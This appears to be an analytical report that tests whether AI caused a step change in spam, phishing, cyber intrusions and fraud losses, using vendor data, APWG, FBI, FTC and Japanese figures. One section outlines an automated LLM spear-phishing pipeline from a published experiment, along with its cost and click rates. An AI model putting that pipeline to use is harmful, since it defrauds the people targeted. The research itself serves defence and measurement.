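The estimate by Hao and colleagues covers one company's customers, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken. Language models help senders who write poor English a lot, so the AI-written share could be lower in spam sent to other countries.

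The study also included only emails that Barracuda's filters had already caught. If spammers send 1,000 emails written by AI and 1,000 written by humans, and a filter catches 70% of the AI-written emails and 90% of the human-written ones, then AI wrote 44% of the caught spam but 75% of the spam that reached an inbox. The estimated share could instead be too high if a filter treats AI writing as suspicious and so catches more AI-written emails. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) describes building an AI-text detector and suggests that its results could help a spam filter.

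Newer models can also bias the estimate by making AI-written emails harder to detect. If the true AI-written share stays at 57% while the detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, the detector flags about 40% of emails instead of 52%. An analyst who still uses the old detection rate would estimate a share of 44% and wrongly conclude that spammers were using AI less. To avoid this, researchers need to generate new test emails with each major model and measure the detection rate again.

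The share may include spam that a person wrote and AI only translated or edited. A spammer may write an email in Russian and have a language model translate it, or write it in English and ask for corrections, and the detector may flag either one. Barracuda points out that legitimate senders use AI for the same purposes. It is therefore more accurate to say that AI wrote or reworded at least 51% of the spam than to say that AI produced it. The figure does not show whether AI chose the targets or planned the scams.

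The estimate is also getting old. Barracuda (2026) noted that MIT Technology Review was still using the April 2025 figure in February 2026, and Forbes used it in March. The share could be much higher in late 2026, but the old detection rates would not be a reliable way to measure it.

### Whether there is more spam

An AI share of 51% doesn't show whether the total amount of spam rose, fell or stayed the same. Suppose spammers used to send 100 million emails a month, all written by humans. If AI only replaced human writing, they still send 100 million, of which AI writes 51 million. If they still send 100 million human-written emails and the AI emails are all additional, the human-written ones now make up 49% of the total, which has grown to about 204 million.

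AI probably has only a small effect on the volume of spam. A spammer can send one text to millions of people, so writing was already a tiny part of the cost of each email. Language models do not provide more addresses or servers, or stop email providers from blocking a sender. They would increase volume mainly by making each email more profitable, for example by helping more emails get past filters.

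The totals that security companies publish are too inconsistent to settle the question. VIPRE detected 226.45 million spam emails among 1.8 billion emails in the second quarter of 2024, or 13%, according to Digitalisation World. SecurityBrief's *Spam stories* reports that VIPRE's figure for the whole year was over 90% of 7.2 billion emails. If both figures used the same definition and the annual total included that quarter, the other three quarters would have needed more than 6.2 billion spam emails among only 5.4 billion emails, so VIPRE must have been counting different things.

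Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* covers a longer period, from 2019 to 2024. It counts dangerous emails that Trend Micro's software caught after Microsoft's or Google's filters had let them through. The count rose by 27% in 2024, but it excludes most ordinary spam and can change with Trend Micro's customer base or the quality of Microsoft's and Google's filters. Phishing with QR codes, which hides a link inside an image, contributed significantly to the rise and does not depend on AI-written text.

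These figures neither establish nor rule out a step change in spam volume after 2022. A proper test would need monthly spam counts from a fixed group of mailboxes, starting several years before ChatGPT's release. The counts would have to use the same definition of spam throughout and include emails that providers reject before delivery. Multiplying each month's total by its AI-written share would then show whether AI-written spam replaced human-written spam or added to it.

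## Phishing: number of attacks and success per attack

A phishing email does harm only if it reaches somebody who acts on it, so the number of emails is just one of four factors:

harm = attempts × share delivered × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a gang sends a million phishing emails, filters let 2% through, one in 500 recipients falls for it, and each victim loses $1,000. The 40 victims lose $40,000 in total. If AI doubled the success rate while better filters cut the delivered share to 1%, the total loss would still be $40,000.

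Most published figures on phishing are counts of attempts. Experiments measure the first stage of success, a click on a link. The share of phishing messages that get delivered is the hardest factor to track over time, because email providers keep changing their filters.

### SlashNext's figure of 1,265%

The best-known claim of a step change in phishing is that it rose by 1,265% after ChatGPT's release. SlashNext, a cybersecurity company, based this figure on threats it had detected between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. SlashNext's chief executive, quoted in Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023), said the timing "is not a coincidence".

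A 1,265% increase means the count grew almost 14-fold in under a year, doubling about every three months. But the comparison starts in the quarter when ChatGPT was released and includes no earlier quarters. If SlashNext's count had already been doubling every three months in 2021, the increase would only continue that trend.

The count also depends on how many customers SlashNext had and what its software could recognise. If the number of protected mailboxes had tripled over the year, the increase per mailbox would have been about 355%. Better detection could also have raised the count, because SlashNext classed 68% of the phishing emails as text-only business email compromise, which older filters often miss.

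It is unclear which count grew by 1,265%. SlashNext says it analysed billions of threats, but it also reports 31,000 threats a day, or only about 11 million a year. The increase is one company's measurement of its own detections, and news stories that repeat it add no further evidence.

### Phishing websites since 2019

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association founded in 2003, has a much longer series. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) defines an "attack" as a unique phishing website that APWG members or the public have reported. APWG counts each site once, even if offenders advertise it through thousands of different links.

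The table gives the counts in thousands. The counts for 2019 to 2021 are quarterly averages, calculated from the annual totals in Communications Today's *Phishing attacks continue to shatter records through end of 2022*.

| Period | Phishing sites per quarter (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 195 |
| 2020 | 461 |
| 2021 | 712 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 1,026 |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 1,098 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 1,271 |
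| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 1,350 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 1,624 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 1,286 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1,130 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 892 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 853 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 971 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,070 |

Phishing was already growing by about 80% a year before ChatGPT, based on an exponential trend fitted to the four annual totals from 2019 to 2022. APWG put the growth at 150% a year, which does not match its own totals. Some of the growth came in bursts. Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks* reports an average of about 77,000 phishing sites a month in the first quarter of 2020, and by August APWG (2020) was recording 200,000. That increase came more than two years before ChatGPT and is larger than any later change in the table.

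The number of phishing sites did not jump in the months around ChatGPT's release. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives 440,508 sites for October, 450,390 for November and 459,139 for December, so the count grew by about 2% in both November and December. Luu and Samuel found a 24% jump in attack reports on AbuseIPDB in the same weeks.

The number of phishing sites reached a record 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2023. The count had grown by about 10% a quarter during 2022, and extending that growth gives an expected 1.50 million. The actual count was 8% higher, well inside the 95% prediction band, which reaches 1.80 million. The band is wide because it is based on four data points, but the growth already under way in 2022 explains most of the record.

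APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives 888,585 phishing sites for the last quarter of 2022, instead of 1,350,037. The higher number must be right, because it equals the sum of the three monthly counts and fits the annual total. Using the lower number as a baseline would make phishing appear to have jumped by 83% in the quarter after ChatGPT's release, when it actually rose by 20%.

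The best evidence for an effect of AI is a rise in the phishing count in April 2023, but it was a spike rather than a level shift. The count reached 597,789 that month, 30% above December. This was four to five months after ChatGPT's release, about when ordinary writers had clearly begun to use it. By June, the count had fallen to 306,847, the lowest since November 2021.

The fall also happened partly because Freenom, a company that gave away web addresses, stopped offering free registrations in January 2023. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023*, phishers had used Freenom's addresses for 14% of all attacks in past years. Losing those attacks would not account for a drop of almost half between April and June, but it does mean that part of the fall was unrelated to AI.

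From July 2025 to June 2026, APWG recorded 3.8 million phishing sites, 20% fewer than in 2022. The count for the second quarter of 2026 was also slightly lower than for the same quarter of 2022. The trend fitted to 2019–2022 projected 39 million sites for the year to June 2026, with a lower limit of about 8 million, so the break in the trend was downward. These counts rule out a lasting step up in the number of phishing sites after 2022, but they do not show that AI reduced phishing, because growth of 80% a year could not have lasted long in any case.

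The count has been rising again, and in June 2026 it reached its highest monthly level since April 2023. Part of the change may come from how reports reach APWG, which warns that email systems sometimes judge phishing emails harmful and stop users from forwarding them to it. The number of distinct email campaigns in its reports fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Swings this large and fast are at least as likely to come from blocked reports as from offenders' behaviour.

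The Cybercrime Information Center, which collects lists of reported phishing links and domains, recorded 303,922 reports from August to October 2020, according to its page *Phishing Activity*. The Center's data show 2,016,654 for the same months of 2025, about 6.6 times as many. APWG's count of sites grew by about half over roughly the same period. The difference may be because phishers now use more links per site, or because the Center receives more lists. Two counts five years apart cannot show whether growth sped up after 2022.

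### Attacks without a website

APWG's count of websites cannot directly refute SlashNext, because many phishing attacks need no website. A fraudulent request for a bank transfer needs no link, and neither does a text message that asks only for a reply. If offenders switched from fake login pages to conversations, the number of sites could fall while phishing as a whole grew.

There are signs of such a move. A study of mobile scams described on Reddit found more scams based on replies in 2022 and 2023. A language model should save the most labour in these scams, since somebody has to answer every victim. But the study could not separate the effect of AI from that of phishing kits, which let people with little skill run a scam, and most of 2022 came before ChatGPT. Crane Authentication, an APWG member, found that phishing by text message rose 40% and phishing by phone rose 20% between the first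 and second quarters of 2026.

Counts of business email compromise are too erratic for a break test. Fortra, another APWG member, saw attempts to obtain a wire transfer rise 57% in the third quarter of 2025, 136% the next quarter, and 88% in the second quarter of 2026, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*. Much of the latest rise came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching along with a forged email exchange between the coach and the victim's boss. One prolific gang can therefore cause an apparent surge, whether or not it uses AI.

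Fortra also records how much money attackers request in the emails. This is only a rough guide to the loss per successful attack, because attackers may not receive what they request. The average request did not rise steadily: it was $83,099 in the second quarter of 2025 and $61,732 a year later, with a low of $42,663 in between.

### Click rates in two experiments

Experiments can show whether AI makes an individual email more effective, which counts of attacks cannot. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, meaning emails tailored to a particular person. They built a tool that gathered information about each target, drew up a profile of the person's weak points and wrote the email. Their 101 participants were in four groups:

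| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The automated emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control emails, but human experts' emails did equally well. The gain therefore came from tailoring the emails, not from any special persuasiveness of AI. AI reduced the human work needed for that tailoring.

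The sample is too small to establish that AI and experts are equally good. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. The 42-point advantage over the control group is much more certain, with an interval from about 19 to 65 points.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, ran a much larger test. They sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Starting from nothing but an email address, their system took these steps:

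1. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results.
2. A language model picked out the information about that person and summarised it in a short profile.
3. Another model chose a plausible sender and wrote an email to fit the profile.

Anyone can download any of the models and run it privately, so an AI company could not have detected or blocked the work. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails, some written by people and some by AI, and tailored emails written by people.

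Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, with no real difference between those written by a person and those written by a model. The click rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. Personalising with AI cost about $0.03 per email. At these rates, personalising 100 emails with AI would add about six clicks for $3.

AI did as well as a skilled person in the first experiment but got fewer than half as many clicks in the second. Chance could explain much of this difference, because the first study's groups were small. Czybik and colleagues also used modest models with little tuning and describe their result as a conservative lower bound. Newer models would probably do better.

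The absolute click rates for automated emails differ even more, at 54% and 10%. Click rates depend on who the recipients are, how busy they are that day and what the email asks for, so a rate from one experiment cannot serve as a baseline for another. Only comparisons between groups within the same experiment are informative.

### From the experiment to the inbox

The experiments show that AI can make targeted phishing cheap, but not that real phishing has become more successful, because that also depends on how many offenders personalise their emails. If 5% of phishing emails switched from generic to AI-personalised, the average click rate in the university experiment would rise from 3.9% to 4.2%, an increase that would be very hard to detect in real data.

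AI could also lower the average success rate while raising the harm. Suppose an offender writes 20 tailored emails a day by hand and 24% of them get a click, or about five. With AI, the same offender sends 1,000 for $30 and 10% get a click, or about 100. The offender gets about 20 times as many clicks despite the lower success rate. Nearly all of the effect comes from the number of attempts, so a researcher who tracked only the success rate would conclude that phishing had become less dangerous.

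Tripling the clicks would also not necessarily triple the breaches, because the victim still has to type in a password and the thief has to use it before anybody notices. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If all the other breaches came from ordinary phishing, a targeted email would be about 1,900 times as likely to cause one as a generic email. Yet even the emails that people tailored by hand got only about six times as many clicks as generic ones. Most of the gap must come from the choice of victims, from what happens after the click, or from the way Barracuda classified breaches.

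Finally, the university's security team cooperated with Czybik and colleagues, whereas real phishers have to get past such teams. A fixed group of organisations could provide better field evidence by recording every year how many real phishing emails reached an inbox and how many recipients gave away a password.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The most recent possible step change involves intrusions into computer systems more than phishing. Since at least August 2026, attackers have used agentic frameworks, software in which a language model searches for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and adjusts when an attempt fails. Security professionals built such tools to test their own defences.

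Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no count (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, Martin had written that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers switched to AI without at first carrying out many more successful attacks, so that AI's share of attacks rose before the total did.

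The NCSC also describes the new attacks as noisy and easy to detect. Defenders may therefore notice a larger fraction of them than of attacks by careful humans. If so, recorded incidents would rise faster than attacks. The agency uses "step change" in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to describe what AI can do, not the number of incidents.

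Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access, gives the number of reports the Commission received each month.

| Month of 2026 | Reports | Leaks affecting more than a million people |
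|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 22 |

From April to September, reports grew by about 13% a month. A log trend fitted to those six months predicts 314 reports for the whole of October, with a 95% prediction band upper limit of about 420. Halfway through the month, the actual count was already almost twice that limit. Noise can't plausibly explain the gap, although six months is too short a baseline to reveal any seasonal pattern. Reports were already high in spring compared with the previous fiscal year, for which Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of only 1,256, or about 105 a month.

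It is much less certain that the number of separate attacks rose fivefold. When a company has handed its data to a contractor, both may report the same leak, so one attack on a cloud provider can produce many reports. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a Japanese information distribution service, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

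Companies may also have looked harder for leaks after the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a public alert about large leaks on 7 October, in the middle of the surge. In 24% of the October reports, the company did not yet know how many people were affected, compared with 3% in April. The Commission warns that its preliminary figures may change.

Greater vigilance doesn't explain the largest leaks well, though, because companies seldom overlook the loss of a million people's data. There were 22 reports of leaks on that scale in 16 days, against 19 in the previous six months. Two other Japanese sources point to a real increase. ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reports that Tokyo Shoko Research found a record number of data leaks at listed companies from January to October. MM Research Institute's survey found that breaches at cloud providers, which had stayed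 below 10 a month until the summer, reached 52 in November. Attacks in Japan have very probably increased sharply, though by less than the number of reports.

The evidence that AI caused this is thinner. Japan's national cybersecurity office describes the use of AI to find and break into targets only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The timing fits better than it did for ChatGPT, because a specific new tool, the open-source agentic framework ARTEX, appeared in July and attackers were using it by August. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX's release page on GitHub disappeared on 8 October, but that 7,596 of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November first appeared after that date. Some of these panels belong to researchers, but removing the original evidently did little to stop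 copies from spreading.

The American warnings confirm that such attacks are happening in several countries, but do not give the number of attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

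The Japanese Commission could settle much of the question with records it already receives. It would need to publish monthly counts for several earlier years, merge reports that concern the same attack, and date each case by the intrusion instead of the report. Leaks from lost laptops and misaddressed emails would make a good control series because AI attackers do not cause them. If reports of those leaks also jumped in October, companies had become more willing to report. For Britain and the United States, the first requirement is a monthly count of all investigated intrusions since at least 2024 that identifies the AI-assisted ones.

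Several more months of data would show whether the rise lasts. Attackers are mostly exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC believes ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If companies fix those weaknesses, reports could fall back within months, even if attackers keep using AI as much as before.

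## Fraud losses over time and across countries

Money lost to fraud is a more direct measure of harm than the number of phishing emails or websites, because it includes only the attempts that worked. The FBI's complaint centre (IC3) has the most useful long series. The table's figures for 2015 to 2018 come from the *2019 Internet Crime Report*, those for 2019 to 2023 from the *2023 Internet Crime Report*, those for 2024 from the *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and those for 2025 from the latest edition. Log growth of 0.23 means losses grew by about 26%. The early values are approximate because the FBI rounded those totals.

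| Year | Complaints | Losses ($ billion) | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 288,012 | 1.1 | |
| 2016 | 298,728 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 2017 | 301,580 | 1.4 | −0.07 |
| 2018 | 351,937 | 2.7 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 467,361 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| 2021 | 847,376 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | 10.3 | 0.40 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | 12.5 | 0.19 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | 16.6 | 0.28 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | 20.877 | 0.23 |

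Total losses did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release. They grew by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022, but by only 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth was also faster before 2022 when measured from 2015, at 38% a year from 2015 to 2022 and 34% a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic.

A log trend fitted to losses from 2015–2022 predicts the next three years fairly well. It gives $12.6 billion for 2023, $17.4 billion for 2024 and $23.9 billion for 2025. Actual losses were slightly lower each year, and the gap reached 13% in 2025.

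AI could still have had a substantial effect. The 95% prediction band for 2025 runs from about $14 billion to $41 billion, so only losses more than 70% above trend would have stood out. Growth of 38% a year could not have lasted indefinitely. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 15% a year, losses without AI would have been $15.7 billion in 2025, and AI could have added the other $5.2 billion. The national total alone can't show whether growth would have slowed without AI.

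### Inflation, the pandemic and cryptocurrency

Inflation makes little difference to the comparison. American consumer prices rose by about 14% from 2019 to 2022 and by about 10% over the next three years. Adjusted for inflation, losses grew by roughly 37% a year in the first period and 23% a year in the second.

The pandemic had a much larger effect. Complaints rose by 69% in 2020, according to the FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report*, although only about 28,500 of them concerned COVID-19 itself. The number of complaints never returned to its earlier level, so there was a step change, but it happened more than two years before ChatGPT. Losses rose by only 20% in 2020, then by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. A baseline covering only 2019 to 2022 therefore includes an unusual boom.

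Part of that boom came from cryptocurrency, which lets criminals move money across borders quickly and irreversibly. The FBI's *2023 Cryptocurrency Fraud Report* lists $5.6 billion in losses from complaints that mention cryptocurrency, 45% more than in 2022. The remaining losses, from other kinds of online crime, follow a different pattern.

| Year | Losses with a mention of cryptocurrency ($ billion) | Other losses ($ billion) | Growth in other losses |
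|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.9 | 6.4 | |
| 2023 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 7% |
| 2024 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 5% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 31% |

The 31% rise in other losses in 2025 is the closest thing to a recent break in the FBI's figures, but some of it may come from changes in labelling. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency more than doubled in 2024, from 69,468 to 149,686, while total complaints fell. If analysts started to apply the label more broadly that year, this would have moved losses out of the "other" column and understated its growth in 2024. Growth in other losses averaged about 17% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is still faster than in 2023 but well below 31%.

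The number of complaints also grew faster in 2025. From 2022 to 2024, it rose by only 7%, while the average loss per complaint rose by half, from about $12,900 to $19,400. In 2025, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by 7%. More people may have fallen victim, or more victims may have reported the fraud.

The age figures suggest that people also filled in the form differently. The share of complaints that included an age rose from 63% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. This inflates the FBI's figure of a 37% rise in complaints from people aged 60 and over. Their share of complaints with a known age fell from 27% to 25%. If people who leave out their age resemble those who give it, complaints from this age group rose by about 10%, and their losses rose by about 39% rather than the official 59%.

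### A few very large losses

Even large individual cases are small relative to the national total. In 2020 a company wired $60 million to a fraudulent account in Hong Kong, equivalent to 1.4% of that year's losses, and the authorities recovered all of it. A New York construction project's $50 million loss in 2023 was 0.4% of that year's total.

The FBI's 2025 total seems to leave out the year's biggest theft, North Korea's theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In the FBI's table, every crime type that would normally cover a hack has losses below $1.5 billion. Including the theft would have raised the year's growth from 26% to about 35%.

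Data errors can be as large as the biggest cases. The FBI's 2025 tables give Oregon $546 million in cryptocurrency losses but only $193 million in losses of all kinds. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the difference between them equals about 8% of the national increase that year.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began to publish a separate figure for complaints that refer to AI. It counted 22,364 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

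Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. The new category would account for only 21% of that increase even if AI had caused every loss in it and no losses of that kind had occurred in 2024. Both assumptions are generous, because criminals were already using AI in 2024 and some victims would have lost their money to an older version of the same scam. The FBI has no 2024 figure for this category.

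The AI category also varies a lot by type of fraud, and the variation doesn't match what we would expect if AI were causing the fastest growth.

| Crime type | AI-related losses in 2025 | Share of the type's losses | Growth in all losses of this type, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | 89% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | 3% |
| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% | 131% |
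| Romance and other abuse of trust | $19 million | 2.0% | 42% |
| Fake jobs | $13 million | 3.5% | 417% |
| Impersonation of government | $7 million | 0.9% | 102% |

Total losses from business email compromise hardly grew in two years, even though AI should help this kind of fraud more than most, because it relies on convincing emails and sometimes on a cloned voice. Losses from fake technical support and government impersonation more than doubled, but victims rarely mentioned AI. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress have had a lot of press attention, but those linked to AI cost victims just over $5 million, or about 0.02% of all losses.

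Some of these amounts are small enough for one case to change them greatly. The $30 million for business email compromise comes from 135 complaints, and one more loss the size of Arup's would nearly double it.

Victims often fail to notice AI, so AI-related losses are probably higher than reported, as the FBI suggests for investment scams. They would have to be 2.4 times the reported figure for AI to account for half of the 2025 increase, and 4.8 times for it to account for the whole increase. Both calculations assume that there were no AI-related losses in 2024 and that AI caused all of those in 2025. If victims would have lost half of the money anyway, AI-related losses would have to be 9.6 times the reported figure to account for the whole increase. They would then total $8.6 billion, or 41% of all losses.

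The FBI's category could quite plausibly undercount the use of AI fivefold. AI would then have played some part in about a fifth of losses, and it was already writing at least half of spam in April 2025. The category is therefore not an upper limit on how much fraud involves AI. It is harder to believe that AI caused nearly all of those losses, because the same criminal groups were stealing billions before they had AI.

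Undercounting the losses that involve AI also cannot hide an acceleration in total reported losses. If the FBI found that AI was involved in another $5 billion of those losses, it would reclassify that money, and the 2025 total would still be $20.877 billion.

The category has other problems. The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. Losses involving both AI and cryptocurrency are $659 million in one table and $742 million in another. Any rise in 2026 will also be hard to interpret, because people are more likely to mention AI in a complaint as they hear more about AI scams.

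### Reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, collects reports of scams both online and offline. Reported losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. This 27% growth is almost the same as in the FBI's series, but the two sources overlap, so the FTC figures are not fully independent confirmation.

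The FTC's earlier totals also show a slowdown. The losses it first reported grew 67% a year, from about $1.9 billion for 2019 to $8.8 billion for 2022. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew about 22% a year.

One FTC statistic did change sharply. The share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed at about 2.6 million. The number who had lost money also rose, from about 0.7 million to 1 million, so the higher share could not be due only to fewer reports from people who had spotted a scam in time. Either scams succeeded more often or victims became more willing to report them.

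The rise fits the idea that AI makes scams more convincing, but it is a single change between two years. The share of people who lost money also depends on which scams are common. About 30% of all complaints to the FBI in 2024 reported an actual loss, but the 59,271 complaints about fake road-toll messages had total losses of only $129,624. A wave of such messages lowers the share, which rises again when the wave ends.

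### What victim surveys add

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a survey of adults, includes fraud that nobody reported. Its estimates of fraud are roughly as follows.

| Year to March | Incidents of fraud |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.7 million |
| 2022 | 4.5 million |
| 2023 | 3.5 million |
| 2024 | 3.2 million |
| 2025 | 4.2 million |

The number of incidents fell after ChatGPT's release and then rose by about 31% in a year. The latest figure is only about 14% higher than in 2020 and is lower than in 2022, when the survey still relied on telephone interviews because of the pandemic. The recent rise would look like a step change to an analyst whose data started in 2024.

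The survey is also slow to show changes. Interviewers ask about the previous 12 months, so somebody interviewed in April 2024 may describe a fraud from April 2023. A sudden rise in fraud would take up to two years to appear fully in the annual estimate. Much of the fraud recorded in the survey is misuse of bank cards and accounts, in which the offender may never talk to the victim. The survey is useful for checking whether fraud is becoming more common, but it poorly captures the few enormous losses that dominate the FBI's total.

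### Comparing groups with different exposure

All of these series share one weakness: other things changed at the same time as AI. Difference-in-differences, which the Reddit study used, reduces this problem. Its simplest form is

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

A is the outcome in the more exposed group, and B is the outcome in the less exposed group. Using logarithms makes the result a proportional difference.

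Two of the FBI's crime types can serve as an example, with romance fraud as the more exposed group and card and cheque fraud as the less exposed one. From 2023 to 2025, romance losses rose from $653 million to $929 million, and card and cheque losses from $174 million to $283 million. The calculation is

(ln 929 − ln 653) − (ln 283 − ln 174) = 0.353 − 0.486 = −0.13

Romance losses therefore ended up about 12% lower than they would have been if they had grown as fast as card and cheque losses.

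This is an effect of AI only if the parallel-trends assumption holds, meaning that losses in the two groups would have changed by the same proportion without AI. Analysts can't check this directly, but they can see whether the groups moved together in earlier years and whether anything else affected only one of them. One such influence was a rise in cheque fraud linked to stolen mail, which the FBI warned about in January 2025. It would push up losses in the comparison group and hide an effect of AI on romance fraud.

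The result depends just as much on the choice of exposed group. Using investment fraud instead of romance fraud gives a relative rise of 16%, and using business email compromise gives a relative fall of 36%. AI should help criminals commit all three, so most of the variation must have other causes. The comparison also starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can only measure the effect of wider use and better tools since then.

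### The United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore

Comparing countries can include all of AI's effects on fraud, so it might seem better. The table uses figures from the FBI, the British banks' association UK Finance, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre and the Singapore Police Force.

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | +61% |
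| Britain | £1.21 billion | £1.17 billion | £1.17 billion | −3% |
| Australia | A$3.1 billion | A$2.7 billion | A$2.0 billion | −35% |
| Singapore | S$0.66 billion | S$0.65 billion | S$1.1 billion | +67% |

Applying the formula to the United States and Australia gives 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92, so American losses were about 2.5 times what they would have been if they had followed Australia's path.

This can't be an effect of access to AI, because people in all four countries could use ChatGPT from the start. Their defences differed much more. Australia opened its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share information among banks, telephone companies and the authorities. Since January 2023, Singapore has required organisations to register any name they use as the sender of text messages. From 2019, many British banks refunded customers who were tricked into making a transfer, and in October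 2024 Britain made refunds of up to £85,000 compulsory in most such cases. The United States has no general rule requiring such refunds.

Australia's losses fell by a third while AI tools were spreading, so AI does not make rising losses inevitable. Good defences may outweigh whatever it adds. But losses might have fallen further without AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI had no effect in Australia.

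We also cannot credit the whole difference to Australia's policies, because the parallel-trends assumption fails badly. In 2022, before AI could have had much effect, losses rose by 80% in Australia, 49% in the United States and 5% in Singapore, and fell by about 8% in Britain. Australia's later fall may partly be a return to normal after an exceptional year.

The countries also count different things. UK Finance collects loss data from banks and card companies, so it includes frauds that victims never reported to the police but can miss money that left through a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI relies on complaints, and more than half of the reported losses involve cryptocurrency. Singapore is small enough for a single case to greatly affect its total, and one victim's loss of S$125 million in 2024 made up more than a quarter of that year's increase in losses.

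Comparing countries is also difficult because fraud can move between them. If Australian banks block more transfers, gangs in Southeast Asia can call Americans instead. American losses would then rise because of Australia's policy, and the difference between the two countries would exaggerate how much fraud the policy had prevented overall.

### Language as a source of exposure

Countries differ more in language than in access to AI. A gang that could already write good English gains less from a language model than a gang that wants to target people in Japan but has nobody who writes Japanese. If AI removes the language barrier, fraud should grow faster in languages that few offenders know.

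Japan's figures fit this prediction. According to the National Police Agency, losses to investment and romance scams that began on social media rose from about ¥46 billion in 2023 to ¥127 billion in 2024. American losses to investment and romance fraud rose by 39% in the same year, so Japanese losses doubled relative to American ones.

Several other factors could explain that growth. The agency began counting these scams separately only in 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and police may have become better at recognising them. Japan also expanded its tax-free investment accounts in January 2024, which drew many inexperienced people into investing and gave scammers a topical pretext. Gangs could also have communicated with Japanese victims without ChatGPT, by recruiting Japanese speakers or using machine translation, which existed long before it.

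A better test would compare many languages over many years. Researchers could rank languages by how few people speak them abroad and how poor machine translation was in 2022, then see whether fraud grew faster in the highest-ranked languages, where language models would help foreign fraudsters most. They could also use the date when language models became fluent in each language. These dates vary, so they are less likely to coincide with a cryptocurrency boom or a new reporting rule.

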